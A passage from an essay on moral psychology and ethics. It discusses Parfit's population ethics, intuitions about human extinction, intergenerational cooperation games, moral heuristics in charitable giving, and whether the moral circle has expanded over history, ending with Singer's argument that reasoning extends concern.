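Parfit (2017) rejects a principle behind the position, that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. The principle implies that we would do nothing wrong if we all chose to have no children and so ended human history. Parfit calls this deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. But a defender of the principle can answer that the absence of those achievements would matter only if someone existed to be deprived of them.

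His *Risky Policy* example is harder to answer. A community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The policy affects whom people marry and when they have children, so after two centuries the victims would never have existed under the safe policy. If their lives are still worth living, the choice wasn't worse for any of them. Most of us still think there was a moral objection to it, so the principle seems false.

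This does not prove that extinction is uniquely bad, because a duty not to cause catastrophes for future people does not imply a duty to create happy people. Counting every possible happy life also seems to lead to what Parfit named the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that avoids both problems.

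Most people do not seem to hold the strict view that possible people do not count. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. The promise of a happy future also tripled the share of British adults who found extinction uniquely bad, though it should make no difference to someone who holds the strict view. Some participants may have minded the loss of human culture rather than the loss of happy lives. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues) found that people preferred a million people at a time for 300,000 years to a billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both cases, so participants evidently valued humanity's survival for its own sake.

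### Care for descendants

Selection favored parents who cared for their children, but it did not favor concern for later descendants too. The dilution of kinship over generations is not enough to explain the difference. A child carries half of a parent's genes, a grandchild a quarter, and a tenth-generation descendant about a thousandth. But if everyone has two surviving children, the number of descendants doubles each time the share halves, so each generation as a group matters as much to selection as the children did.

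A better explanation for weak concern about future generations is that a forager could do little to help people ten generations later except raise children well. Selection could not favor a separate feeling about distant descendants that led to no useful action. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* adds that distant events are harder to predict and that waiting for them means giving up more in the meantime.

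This account fits the Swedes' declining allocations. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) conclude that concern for the distant future is unlikely to become a lasting human value while people remain partial to themselves and those near them. However, inattention would produce much the same results as a missing evolved response, and the surveys and the reminder don't let us distinguish the two.

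Culture can also create obligations that reach well beyond grandchildren. The Confucian philosopher Mencius considered failing to leave descendants the worst offense against one's parents, and people often credit the Haudenosaunee of North America with the principle that leaders should consider the seventh generation. A descendant seven generations away carries less than 1 percent of a person's genes. Whole societies have taught such duties, which is evidence against a fixed limit on concern, though regard for ancestors has declined in many places. Duties to a family line do not necessarily extend to other people's descendants. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, Chinese participants were no more likely than Americans to call extinction bad, although a sample of 143 internet users is a poor test of a tradition's influence.

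Agneman and colleagues tried to appeal directly to people's feelings for their families. Some of their 1,615 participants learned how many descendants they could expect over 250 years and divided imaginary resources before giving their views on climate policies. They supported the policies about 0.4 points more on a ten-point scale than participants who gave their views first. The increase may have come from learning the number of descendants or from dividing the resources.

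### Saving for the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) used a game to test whether people would leave something for others who could never repay them. Each "generation" was a group of five with a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

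When people chose individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10. But in the 18 games that had a second generation, only 4 pools survived the first, and none lasted to the fourth. In another set of 20 games, everyone voted on how much to take and each person received the median amount. All 20 pools survived throughout.

The arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose each player has a 68 percent chance of choosing 10 and otherwise chooses 20. One player choosing 20 brings the total to 60 and destroys the pool, so it survives only if all five choose 10, which happens about 15 percent of the time. Under the voting rule, three players choosing 10 are enough, and the chance rises to 81 percent. Voting also reassured people that others could not take advantage of them, and the share choosing 10 or less rose to 88 percent. At that rate, the chance that a majority chooses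 10 or less is almost 99 percent.

Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three of the five people. In simulations based on participants' choices, 1.5 percent of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five.

Other changes to the game had weaker effects. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that letting members of a generation punish one another partly succeeded in promoting cooperation with future generations. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players given a 50 percent chance of inheriting the resource themselves cooperated more, except when they heard recordings of people chatting.

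*Legacy motives* are desires to have an influence that outlasts one's life. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, tested them in China with a version of the game in which three players, two of them simulated, had to put 15 of their combined 30 tokens into a shared forest. People who first wrote about making a lasting difference gave 6.5 of their 10 tokens on average. The control group gave 5.7, which was also more than the 5 that an equal split required. A writing task about being remembered well produced no significant increase, perhaps because the game was anonymous.

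Results outside the game are more modest. *Responsibility to future generations* compared five ways of encouraging concern, including a legacy task and writing a letter to someone in the future. Most effects were small, and only the letter increased donations to charity.

The games show that many people will give up money for a group that cannot repay them, but the later "generations" were other participants in the same experiment, not people living centuries from now. Players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, whereas nobody knows the equivalent figure for a risk of extinction. The voting rule saved the pools because most players already wanted to save them, so it does little to protect future people from a majority that would rather spend the money on healthcare.

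## Are these intuitions errors or sensible rules of thumb?

A voter who ranks healthcare above preventing human extinction may have overlooked something, or she may have considered it and have different priorities. Anyone who calls her judgment an error needs a standard. The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses a utilitarian one, the total good that results from a choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein assumes only that consequences matter to some extent, which someone who also cares about rights can accept. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges a rule by how well it achieves a given goal in a given environment, and does not say which moral goals people should have.

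Some people accept none of these standards as a complete test of right and wrong. Sunstein's *Is Deontology a Heuristic?* contrasts consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, with deontologists, who believe some acts are wrong even when the results are good.

### Good rules in the wrong place

A *moral heuristic* is a simple rule for making quick moral judgments, and it usually serves its purpose. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* that people use such rules, which make sense in ordinary cases, but sometimes make moral errors by applying them where the reasons for them no longer hold.

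One of Sunstein's examples is the rule that we should punish betrayals of trust, which works well for babysitters and security guards. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2 percent chance of dying, while drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance of being killed by the airbag itself. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although people preferred a 1.01 percent risk to a 2 percent risk when none of the risk came from a safety device. Sunstein thinks they were treating an airbag like a disloyal guard. Koehler and Gershoff reply that a safety device that kills can also damage public trust in manufacturers and regulators. It can, but few people would nearly double their own risk of death to protect that trust.

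Baron compares people's choices with their likely consequences. He and Ilana Ritov (1993) asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would lead the company to make a safer product. In another, it would lead the company to withdraw the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most respondents, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both versions. In a related study, people would rather make a company clean up its own harmless waste than spend the same money cleaning up much more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed.

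Baron would call both preferences mistakes, because they leave people less safe. Someone who thinks a penalty should match the offense regardless of the consequences could disagree, and Sunstein admits he can't prove that person wrong. But many people who want companies punished also want safer vaccines, and the respondents may not have noticed the conflict.

### Dividing money between charities

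Baron and Ewa Szymanska reported in 2011 that donors follow several rules that can waste money. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, registered their methods in advance and repeated the four studies with 1,403 Americans. Participants read about two charities side by side and divided an imaginary donation between them.

| How the charities differ | Average division | Does the division cost lives? |
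|---|---|---|
| One spends $100 of every $1,000 on advertising, the other $200 | 73–75% to the lower spender | No, both prevent five deaths per $1,000 |
| One had lower costs in the past | 60–70% to that one | No, both now do equally well |
| One helps children in the participant's country, the other children elsewhere | 61–65% to the first | No, the children are equally needy |
| One saves a life for $10,000, the other for $12,500 | 19% to the more expensive one | Yes |
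| One has a single project with a 75% chance of success, the other several with a 70% chance each | 31% to the one with several | It lowers the expected number of children helped |

All of these preferences also appeared in the original studies. Baron and Szymanska had reported a fifth preference, for donations over taxes that achieve the same result, but the new evidence for it is doubtful. One of the four questions used to measure it asked which arrangement gave people more freedom of choice, and donating obviously does. When Chan and Feldman removed that question, the preference disappeared in four of the five scenarios.

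In the first three rows of the table, people respond to facts that make no difference to how much good a donation does. These preferences would do harm only if the charity they favored were less effective. The fourth row does involve a loss, because the cheaper charity can save 100 lives with $1 million, whereas the average division of that money saves about 96.

The last row is not clearly a mistake. In a more detailed version of that question, a single project has a 75 percent chance of helping 10,000 children, and each of five smaller projects has a 70 percent chance of helping 2,000. The single project helps 7,500 children on average, and the five together help 7,000. But if the five succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for the single project. A cautious donor might gladly accept helping 500 fewer children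 on average to be almost certain of helping someone.

Participants also gave about two-thirds of their money to a charity whose administrative costs another donor would pay. Chan and Feldman treat this as a bias because both charities spend the same proportion of their funds on administration. But if the other donor pays only when the participant gives, each dollar the participant gives sends twice as much to the children, so the choice seems sensible.

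The money was imaginary, so these percentages may not predict real donations well. Participants gave 65 percent to a charity that kept its donors anonymous, but Chan and Feldman cite a study of the fundraising site GoFundMe in which only 33 percent of donors gave anonymously. If a few careless participants divided everything equally, that could also make a preference for spreading donations look stronger than it is.

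### When a simple rule beats a calculation

In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) objects to treating calculation as the ideal. Calculation finds the best option in what he calls a *small world*, where we know every alternative, every consequence and every probability. In a *large world*, we have to estimate them, and errors in our estimates can make calculation do worse than a crude rule.

His main example comes from investment. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best mix of assets, but he divided his own retirement money equally among the options. Researchers later compared the two approaches and found that equal division did better, even when the calculation used ten years of stock prices. With 50 assets, an investor would need about 500 years of data for the calculation to do better.

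*Ecological rationality* is the fit between a simple rule and the structure of the environment where people use it. Gigerenzer illustrates it with organ donation, where many people follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it". About 12 percent of Germans, who have to sign up, were potential donors when he wrote, compared with 99.9 percent of Austrians, who have to opt out. A Dutch campaign that sent 12 million letters about organ donation had practically no effect. In an online experiment, Americans imagined they had just moved to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status. More than 80 percent ended up as donors when that was the default, about twice as many as when they had to opt in. Todd and Gigerenzer conclude in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that knowing which rules people use can help us design better environments for them.

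Gigerenzer's argument is less convincing as a defense of the charity answers, because the questionnaire creates a small world in which participants know how many lives each dollar saves. Real donors seldom know this, and heavy spending on advertising might be a sign of a badly run charity. Avoiding such charities could then be a useful rule, but only if charities that spend less on advertising tend to save more lives, which researchers can check. The investment example also has an agreed measure of success, whereas we can't show that a moral rule outperforms calculation until we agree on what the rule should achieve.

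### Why the best rule may usually be wrong

A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone burns toast is a nuisance, but that is better than missing a fire, which can be fatal. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss argued in 2000 that natural selection has built similar biases into human judgment. Their theory, *error management*, holds that when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, selection favors a rule that often leads to the less harmful one.

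Suppose that a forager hears a faint cry that may come from a child in danger or from a bird. If it is a bird, going to look costs her F. If it is a child, staying where she is costs M. When the probability of a child is p, she should go if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 100, she should go whenever the probability is above about 1 percent. The table compares two fixed rules under these values and under two changes.

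| Situation | Chance that it is a child | Cost of a false alarm | Average cost of always going | Average cost of never going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Real emergencies are rarer | 0.1% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| False alarms cost more | 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 5 |

In the original situation, always going is the better rule, although it is wrong 19 times out of 20. When only one cry in a thousand is real, the same rule is ten times worse than ignoring every cry. Someone who receives hundreds of messages from strangers claiming to have a sick child, most of them fraudulent, is in a similar position. The rule also becomes a bad one if false alarms do enough harm. In any of these situations, a listener who could tell a child from a bird would do better than either rule.

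The example counts only harm to the listener. Suspicion of cheats may have evolved because a false accusation did the accuser little harm, but it can badly harm an innocent person. A rule can therefore maximize fitness and still be unjust. Researchers also rarely know how harmful each kind of mistake was in ancestral settings, so it is easy to invent harms that would justify almost any bias.

### Trusting feelings about unfamiliar problems

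Greene argues in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) that we should rely less on automatic moral responses to unfamiliar problems. He compares the mind to a camera with quick, efficient automatic settings and a slower but more flexible manual mode. In his view, an automatic response can work well only if genetic evolution, cultural learning or personal experience has shaped it to do so. When none of these has given us adequate experience with a problem, it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our feelings about it were reliable, so we should reason about it instead.

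Kelly (2016), in *Moral Cheesecake, Evolved Psychology, and the Debunking Impulse*, favors criticizing particular intuitions over arguing that evolution undermines moral knowledge as a whole. He compares a specialized mental mechanism to a corkscrew, which is excellent for opening wine but clumsy for most other jobs.

Greene's argument seems right about a problem like climate change, which no earlier generation faced. It is harder to apply to a donation to distant strangers, because charity is an old custom even if bank transfers are new. Greene's recommendation to calculate when a problem is unfamiliar is also in tension with Gigerenzer's view, because we often lack reliable numbers for such problems. Even when our feelings about a problem are unreliable, a calculation may not do better.

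In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton replied that intuition is much more flexible than a camera's automatic setting. He thinks our emotional system learns continually from experience, builds expectations about what is risky or valuable, and applies them to new situations. For example, someone who has lived in several big cities may sense that a friendly stranger is a swindler before she can say why, even if she has never seen that particular swindle.

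Railton's account gives us a reason to trust intuitions that have had a chance to improve through feedback. A nurse soon finds out whether a patient who looked unwell got worse. But a donor may never learn what her money achieved, and nobody can learn about human extinction from repeated experience. Railton and Greene may therefore agree about many cases, since both think experience can make intuition reliable. They disagree more about how reliable a well-trained intuition is in cases unlike those that trained it.

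Emotion does not have to make altruism less effective. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) reports that, among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, those with greater empathic ability gave more to effective charities and made more even-handed and effective choices in moral vignettes. This finding is correlational, and empathic ability is not the same as reliable intuition, but it is evidence against the idea that people must set feeling aside to judge well.

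### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the psychology in arguments like Greene's gives their conclusions very little support. Experiments can show that people judge a killing partly by whether the killer used muscular force, but not that muscular force is morally irrelevant. That requires a moral judgment, and a critic who bases it on utilitarianism assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

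Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, makes the related complaint that Sunstein has a theory of moral errors but none of moral competence. Mikhail also defends using strange cases such as the trolley problem, because scientists often use unfamiliar stimuli to discover how a mind works. Sunstein replies that learning how people reach a judgment gives us no reason to trust it.

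Greene accepts that he needs moral premises but thinks some of them are uncontroversial. If research shows that a defendant's race affects jurors' sentences, nearly everyone will agree that those sentences are unreliable, whatever moral theory they hold. Muscular force may be similar, since people tend to say it should not matter. Someone who says this but condemns pushing a man more than dropping him through a trapdoor is inconsistent. But she can become consistent by objecting either less to the push or more to the trapdoor, and the experiments do not show which she should do.

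### Judgments that people take back

Critics can avoid much of this dispute by asking whether people stand by their judgments. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) found that people who saw a single charity would give more if its overhead was low, regardless of how many lives it saved per dollar. When others saw two charities together, that preference disappeared, according to Chan and Feldman's summary. Overhead, like the broken saucers in Hsee's dinner sets, is easy to judge alone, but few people know what a good price for saving a life is. If donors choose the more effective charity once they can compare, their earlier preference was probably a mistake about how to achieve what they wanted.

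Participants in the 2025 replication also saw both charities and still preferred the one that spent less on advertising. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because the charities in the replication saved equal numbers of lives, so advertising spending could only break the tie.

Dividing money between a better and a worse charity also looks like a mistake by many donors' own standards. Chan and Feldman asked 350 participants which division was right or felt best, and which was most efficient or would do the most good. Participants gave something to the worse charity in 32 percent of their answers to the first pair of questions and 28 percent of their answers to the second. If they were knowingly sacrificing efficiency for fairness, the second figure should have been close to zero. Most of the waste therefore seems to come from carelessness or a false belief about what does the most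 good. Both deontologists and utilitarians can call such a false belief an error.

Some answers are too unstable to reveal a settled view. Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) asked people to choose between programs and concluded that respondents valued one life saved today as much as 45 lives saved in 100 years. But when Shane Frederick (2003) asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most called them equally bad. Anyone who gives both answers has a reason to reconsider, though the conflict alone doesn't show which answer to give up.

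The preference for one's own country is different. In one of the replication studies, participants were asked to choose the "right allocation" while "ignoring your own feelings", and knew that both charities were equally efficient. They still favored children in a distant part of the United States over children in India, China, Africa or Eastern Europe. Baron can call this an error, but the participants had already seen both options side by side, so to persuade them he would have to argue that foreign children matter as much as American ones.

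## Has the moral circle expanded over history?

The Americans who favored children in their own country still gave more than a third of the money to children abroad. Many writers think people a few centuries ago would have given foreigners much less, because the moral circle has widened since then. The claim that it has widened holds up fairly well for certain groups of people over the past 250 years, but it is much harder to defend for all of history or for animals.

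### From advice to history

The Stoic philosopher Hierocles, who wrote in the second century, pictured each person at the center of concentric circles containing close family, then more distant relatives, neighbors, fellow citizens and finally the whole human race. He advised his readers to draw the outer circles inward, for example by calling a cousin "brother". This was advice, not a claim that people were becoming more generous.

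The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that concern at first covers only the family, then spreads to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals (quoted in Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle*). Charles Darwin described a similar expansion two years later in *The Descent of Man*. Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which opens with Lecky's passage, made the idea famous and credited much of the expansion to reasoning.

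Concern for all humanity is an old ideal. The philosopher Hierocles recommended it in an empire that relied on slaves, so philosophers' ideals are a poor guide to how people treated one another.

### Four things that could expand

"Expansion" could mean that laws protect more beings, that people say more beings matter, that people treat more beings well, or that they give more weight to beings who already counted for something. The image of a circle makes the last meaning easy to overlook. Many slave states in the United States made it a crime to murder an enslaved person, though courts seldom convicted a white killer. Enslaved people were partly inside the circle, but their interests counted for very little beside their owners'.

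None of these measures can show that a change is an improvement. *Moral progress*, a review of recent philosophy, notes that some cultural relativists think we cannot compare the moralities of different societies. Historians can still count the countries that permit slavery without settling that dispute.

### Slavery and forced labor

Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Practice often changed much later than the law. Our World in Data's *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor* (2026) uses country experts' ratings of how common forced labor was and whether the state accepted it. By this measure, 165 of 174 countries had large-scale forced labor in 1789. Almost 100 still had it at the end of the Second World War, 31 in 1975 and 9 in 2024. Much of the decline came when colonial systems of forced labor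 ended.

The figures depend on some debatable choices. France and Portugal appear as free of large-scale forced labor since 1789 because their colonies count as separate countries. China leaves the list in 1979, although Our World in Data accepts that it could reasonably stay because of reports that the government forces Uyghurs to work. Including such targeted cases for every country would not change the overall decline.

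IOM's *50 Million People Worldwide in Modern Slavery* estimates that 28 million people were still in forced labor in 2021 and 22 million were in forced marriage, about ten million more in total than in 2016. Forced labor accounts for only 2.7 million of the increase, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*.

The share of humanity in forced labor must have been at least six times as high around 1860 as it is today, although campaigners sometimes say that more people are enslaved now than ever before. Russia then had some 23 million privately owned serfs, and the United States had nearly 4 million enslaved people. Together they had almost as many people in forced labor as the whole world has now, and the world's population was about a sixth of today's. This comparison doesn't count anyone in forced labor in Africa, India or Brazil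 at the time.

The law also has gaps. No country now recognizes legal ownership of a person, but Monash University's *slavery is still not illegal in half the world's countries* reports that 94 states had no criminal law against enslaving someone. Governments had assumed that abolishing legal ownership left nothing to prohibit. In December 2026, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission called in *One hundred years after the Slavery Convention* for an end to *kafala*, which ties a migrant worker's right to stay in the country to a single employer.

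### Torture and cruel punishment

In the early eighteenth century, courts in much of continental Europe still tortured suspects to get confessions. Prussia abolished the practice in 1754, Austria in 1776 and France in the 1780s. Britain stopped burning women at the stake in 1790. By the end of 2024, 113 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes.

But a history that begins in 1750 starts when torture was at a high point. Gwern describes a cycle in parts of northern Europe, where torture was rare before Roman rule, common under it, and rare again when later societies relied on juries and fines. Torture then returned as centralized states revived Roman law. China went through more than one such cycle.

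Some cruelty has also moved out of public view. The US Justice Department counted 935 confirmed cases of sexual abuse in American prisons and jails in 2008, but after surveying inmates, it estimated 216,000 victims. Gwern doubts that such prisons are much better than flogging, since spectators could at least count the lashes. Most prisoners might still choose prison over being broken on the wheel, but treatment has improved less than the laws against cruel punishment suggest.

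### Women and minorities

Women won the vote in national elections in New Zealand in 1893 and in Switzerland in 1971. English law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property until the late nineteenth century, and he could legally rape her until a court ruling in 1991. Few husbands in 1850 would have said their wives did not matter, but the law gave women's interests less weight than men's and often let men decide what those interests were.

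In the United States, laws, attitudes and behavior on interracial marriage have changed together. The Supreme Court struck down the last state bans in 1967. In Gallup polls, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. Some people may tell pollsters what they think they ought to say, but the share of newlyweds who married someone of another race or ethnicity also rose, from 3 percent in 1967 to 17 percent in 2015. Acceptance of other minorities is far from universal, and sex between men is still a crime in about a third of countries.

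### Animals

Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for laying hens in 2012. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 percent of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, but only about 5 percent of Americans call themselves vegetarians.

Meanwhile, the number of animals that people kill for food has grown greatly. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 87.9 billion land animals, or about 11 per person. That was up 1.85 percent from 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) cites an estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals live on factory farms. It also gives a figure of 111 billion farmed fish, with a range of 39 to 216 billion.

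Chicken explains most of the increase in land animals killed for food. The average person ate 2.86 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 in 2022, according to Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day*. It takes well over a hundred chickens to yield as much meat as one steer, so people who switch from beef to chicken cause many more deaths even if they eat the same amount of meat.

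*The moral circle is not a circle* argues that factory farming probably did not shrink the moral circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. That may be true of people's feelings, since our ancestors might also have built factory farms if they had known how. But if expansion means treating more beings well, the moral circle has shrunk sharply over the past 60 years.

Stated concern for animals also seems to weaken when it becomes inconvenient. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that people are less likely to include animals in their moral circle when they are about to eat meat.

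### A scale for the living

Crimston and colleagues developed the *Moral Expansiveness Scale* to measure how widely and how strongly a person's concern extends. Participants place 30 people, animals, plants and places in one of four zones:

- **Inner circle (3 points):** the highest concern, with a personal obligation to ensure their welfare.
- **Outer circle (2 points):** moderate concern and a much weaker obligation.
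- **Fringes (1 point):** minimal concern and no obligation.
- **Outside (0 points):** no moral standing.

The table shows average scores from an online sample of Americans surveyed by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) in *Moral expansiveness short form*. Each category contains three entries.

| Category | One of its entries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Close friend | 2.90 |
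| In-group | Fellow citizen | 2.06 |
| Revered people | Charity worker | 1.90 |
| Marginalized people | Refugee | 1.79 |
| Out-group | Foreign citizen | 1.54 |
| Environment | Coral reef | 1.36 |
| Highly sentient animals | Chimpanzee | 1.30 |
| Less sentient animals | Chicken | 1.16 |
| Plants | Apple tree | 1.05 |
| Villains | Murderer | 0.46 |

These averages add up to a total of about 47 out of 90. The total combines breadth and depth, so people with very different moral circles can get the same score. Someone who puts all 30 entries in the outer circle scores 60, and so does someone who puts 20 in the inner circle and excludes the other 10.

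The scale predicts some other answers moderately well. Scores correlated at .31 with preferring policies that help foreigners over policies that help Americans, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* found that people with higher scores supported impartial helping more strongly and, in some cases, behaved more altruistically. But answers about the moral circle depend partly on how the question is asked. Crimston and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had larger circles when deciding whom to exclude than when deciding whom to include.

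People who lived in past centuries can't take this questionnaire. Even if a medieval villager could, it would miss much of what the villager cared about, because its list omits gods, saints, ancestors and future people. Crimston and colleagues write that there "seems little doubt" that moral boundaries have expanded, but they support this with other theorists' work and recent examples, not with historical scores.

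### Gods, ancestors and witches

Gwern thinks the moral circle may have shifted rather than expanded. Ancient Greeks believed that a city put itself in danger if it ignored the gods' wishes or property, and many peoples have held certain animals sacred. Newborns and fetuses have gained and lost protection several times. An early Roman law ordered fathers to kill badly deformed infants, Christians later banned infanticide, and many countries now permit abortion.

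People do much less for the dead than they once did. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that people would pray for his soul, and he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reported that it was down to two prayers a year. Gwern suspects that people also care less about their descendants than they used to, citing public debt and low birth rates, but admits that the evidence is poor. Parents who have fewer children may be doing more for each one.

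Other apparent moral changes are changes in factual belief. The writer C. S. Lewis pointed out that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, so the change doesn't show that people became kinder.

Gwern uses this argument to discount some supposed progress, but it also applies to much of the supposed narrowing. A person who stops sacrificing to Apollo because she no longer believes he exists has not become less considerate. Gwern responds that many modern believers neglect their own gods too. Ancestors are a better example of narrowing, because everyone agrees that Wykeham existed. People disagree about whether anyone can still wrong him, which is partly a moral question.

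The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of examples. Changes in slavery, torture and women's rights suggest that the circle has widened, while changes in how people treat gods, the dead and prisoners suggest that it has narrowed. A fair test would start from a list of everything past societies cared about, compiled without knowing whether concern for each item had since grown or shrunk.

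Some examples are also ambiguous. Crimston and colleagues mention that New Zealand gave the Whanganui River the legal status of a person in 2017. Local Māori, who had campaigned for about 170 years, have long regarded the river as an ancestor, so the law gave legal force to a very old concern.

### Is everyone getting worse?

Many people would reject the idea of moral progress for the simpler reason that they think people are becoming less moral. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, analyzed data from about 12.5 million participants and found this belief in at least 60 countries. People have held it for at least 70 years, but their reports of how moral their contemporaries are have not declined over that time.

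Laboratory games give a similar result. Cooperation in 511 experiments rose by about 10 percentage points over roughly six decades, according to Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) and PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023). Mastroianni and Gilbert paid people for accurate guesses about this change, and the participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 points. Mastroianni and Gilbert think that bad news attracts more attention than good news and bad memories fade faster than good ones.

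The survey data go back only to 1949 and come mostly from the United States. People may also have raised their standards, in which case steady ratings could hide a real improvement. The ratings also concern how people behave in general, not which beings they think matter. They give good reason to distrust the feeling that morality is collapsing, but they are not evidence that the moral circle has grown.

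### How much expansion is left?

The decline of slavery withstands these objections best. The figures cover nearly every country, including those where forced labor persisted, and a change in factual beliefs cannot explain all of the decline. Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were unfit for freedom, but several southern states made it illegal to teach them to read. Those laws would have been pointless if slaveholders had thought enslaved people could not learn.

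It is less clear that slaveholders came to care more about the people they enslaved. In Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves by revolt, and American slavery ended in a civil war. The gains in women's and minorities' legal standing also followed long campaigns by those groups. Legal protections can therefore expand before people in power become more sympathetic, although the figures on interracial marriage suggest that attitudes can change later.

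Over about the past 250 years, living human beings have gained protection and standing in most of the world. This expansion does not extend to farmed animals, and there is no good evidence of a steady trend before it. Genetic change is unlikely to explain it, because 250 years is only about ten human generations. So the psychology that people inherited from foragers is evidently compatible with both slave markets and their abolition.

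## Does reasoning extend moral concern?

If genetic change did not end slavery, the cause must be a change in how people lived, felt or thought. Singer (1981) emphasizes thinking in *The Expanding Circle*. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on intending to go a few meters may find it hard to get off before the end.

### Singer's escalator

The argument has four steps:

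1. Natural selection favored reasoning because it helped people find food and avoid danger, not because it made them fair.
2. People who live together and can talk have to justify themselves. If a woman takes nuts that a neighbor gathered but lets nobody take hers, the others will ask how the two cases differ.
3. "It benefits me" will not satisfy them. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, such as that good warriors deserve more nuts. She may say this only because she is a good warrior, but it commits her to taking fewer nuts when her skills decline.
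4. The same question then arises between groups. If benefiting herself does not justify taking a neighbor's nuts, benefiting her tribe does not justify robbing another tribe.

Singer thinks that nothing stops this process until concern covers every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

The first step is meant to explain why people feel a general benevolence toward strangers who never repay it, when selection should have eliminated that feeling. If people care about strangers because they can reason, selection could not remove that concern without damaging an ability they need every day. Singer acknowledges that this explanation works only if reasoning and concern for strangers are hard to separate. That is doubtful, since selection could leave people able to follow the argument but unmoved by it, and Singer himself notes that some swindlers reason brilliantly.

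His historical evidence includes the golden rule, which appears in Jewish, Confucian and Indian texts. He thinks it would be puzzling for so many traditions to arrive at the rule independently if ethics came only from helping relatives and partners. This is fair evidence that people who think hard about ethics tend toward impartiality, but many societies that revered these texts also kept slaves.

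### What a consistent nationalist can say

An egoist who says everyone should pursue their own interests applies the same rule to everyone. She can also be an egoist in private and talk about fairness in public. Singer admits this hypocrisy involves no contradiction, and he relies on most people finding it uncomfortable to deceive their friends.

A nationalist has an easier reply. He can argue that every government should put its own citizens first without claiming that his country matters more than any other. The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why this is consistent. Gert holds that a person is impartial only in some respect and toward some group, so a nationalist can be impartial among his fellow citizens without being impartial among all humans. Singer accepts a similar principle for families, that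 I may favor my relatives if you may favor yours.

Consistency still constrains the nationalist. He can't defend invading a neighbor on grounds he would reject if the neighbor invaded his country. Consistency may therefore lead him to leave foreigners alone, but not to care about them as much as his compatriots.

In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer conceded that part of his argument fails. It is a fact that my interests are one set among many, but the claim that they are no more important than yours is a moral one, and he had denied that such claims could be true independently of anyone's preferences. He became more sympathetic to the view that some moral claims are objectively true, but he also accepted Parfit's point that people can have a reason to do something without being motivated to do it. So even if impartiality is correct, we still need evidence that arguments for it have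 changed anyone's behavior.

### Revising a judgment or defending it

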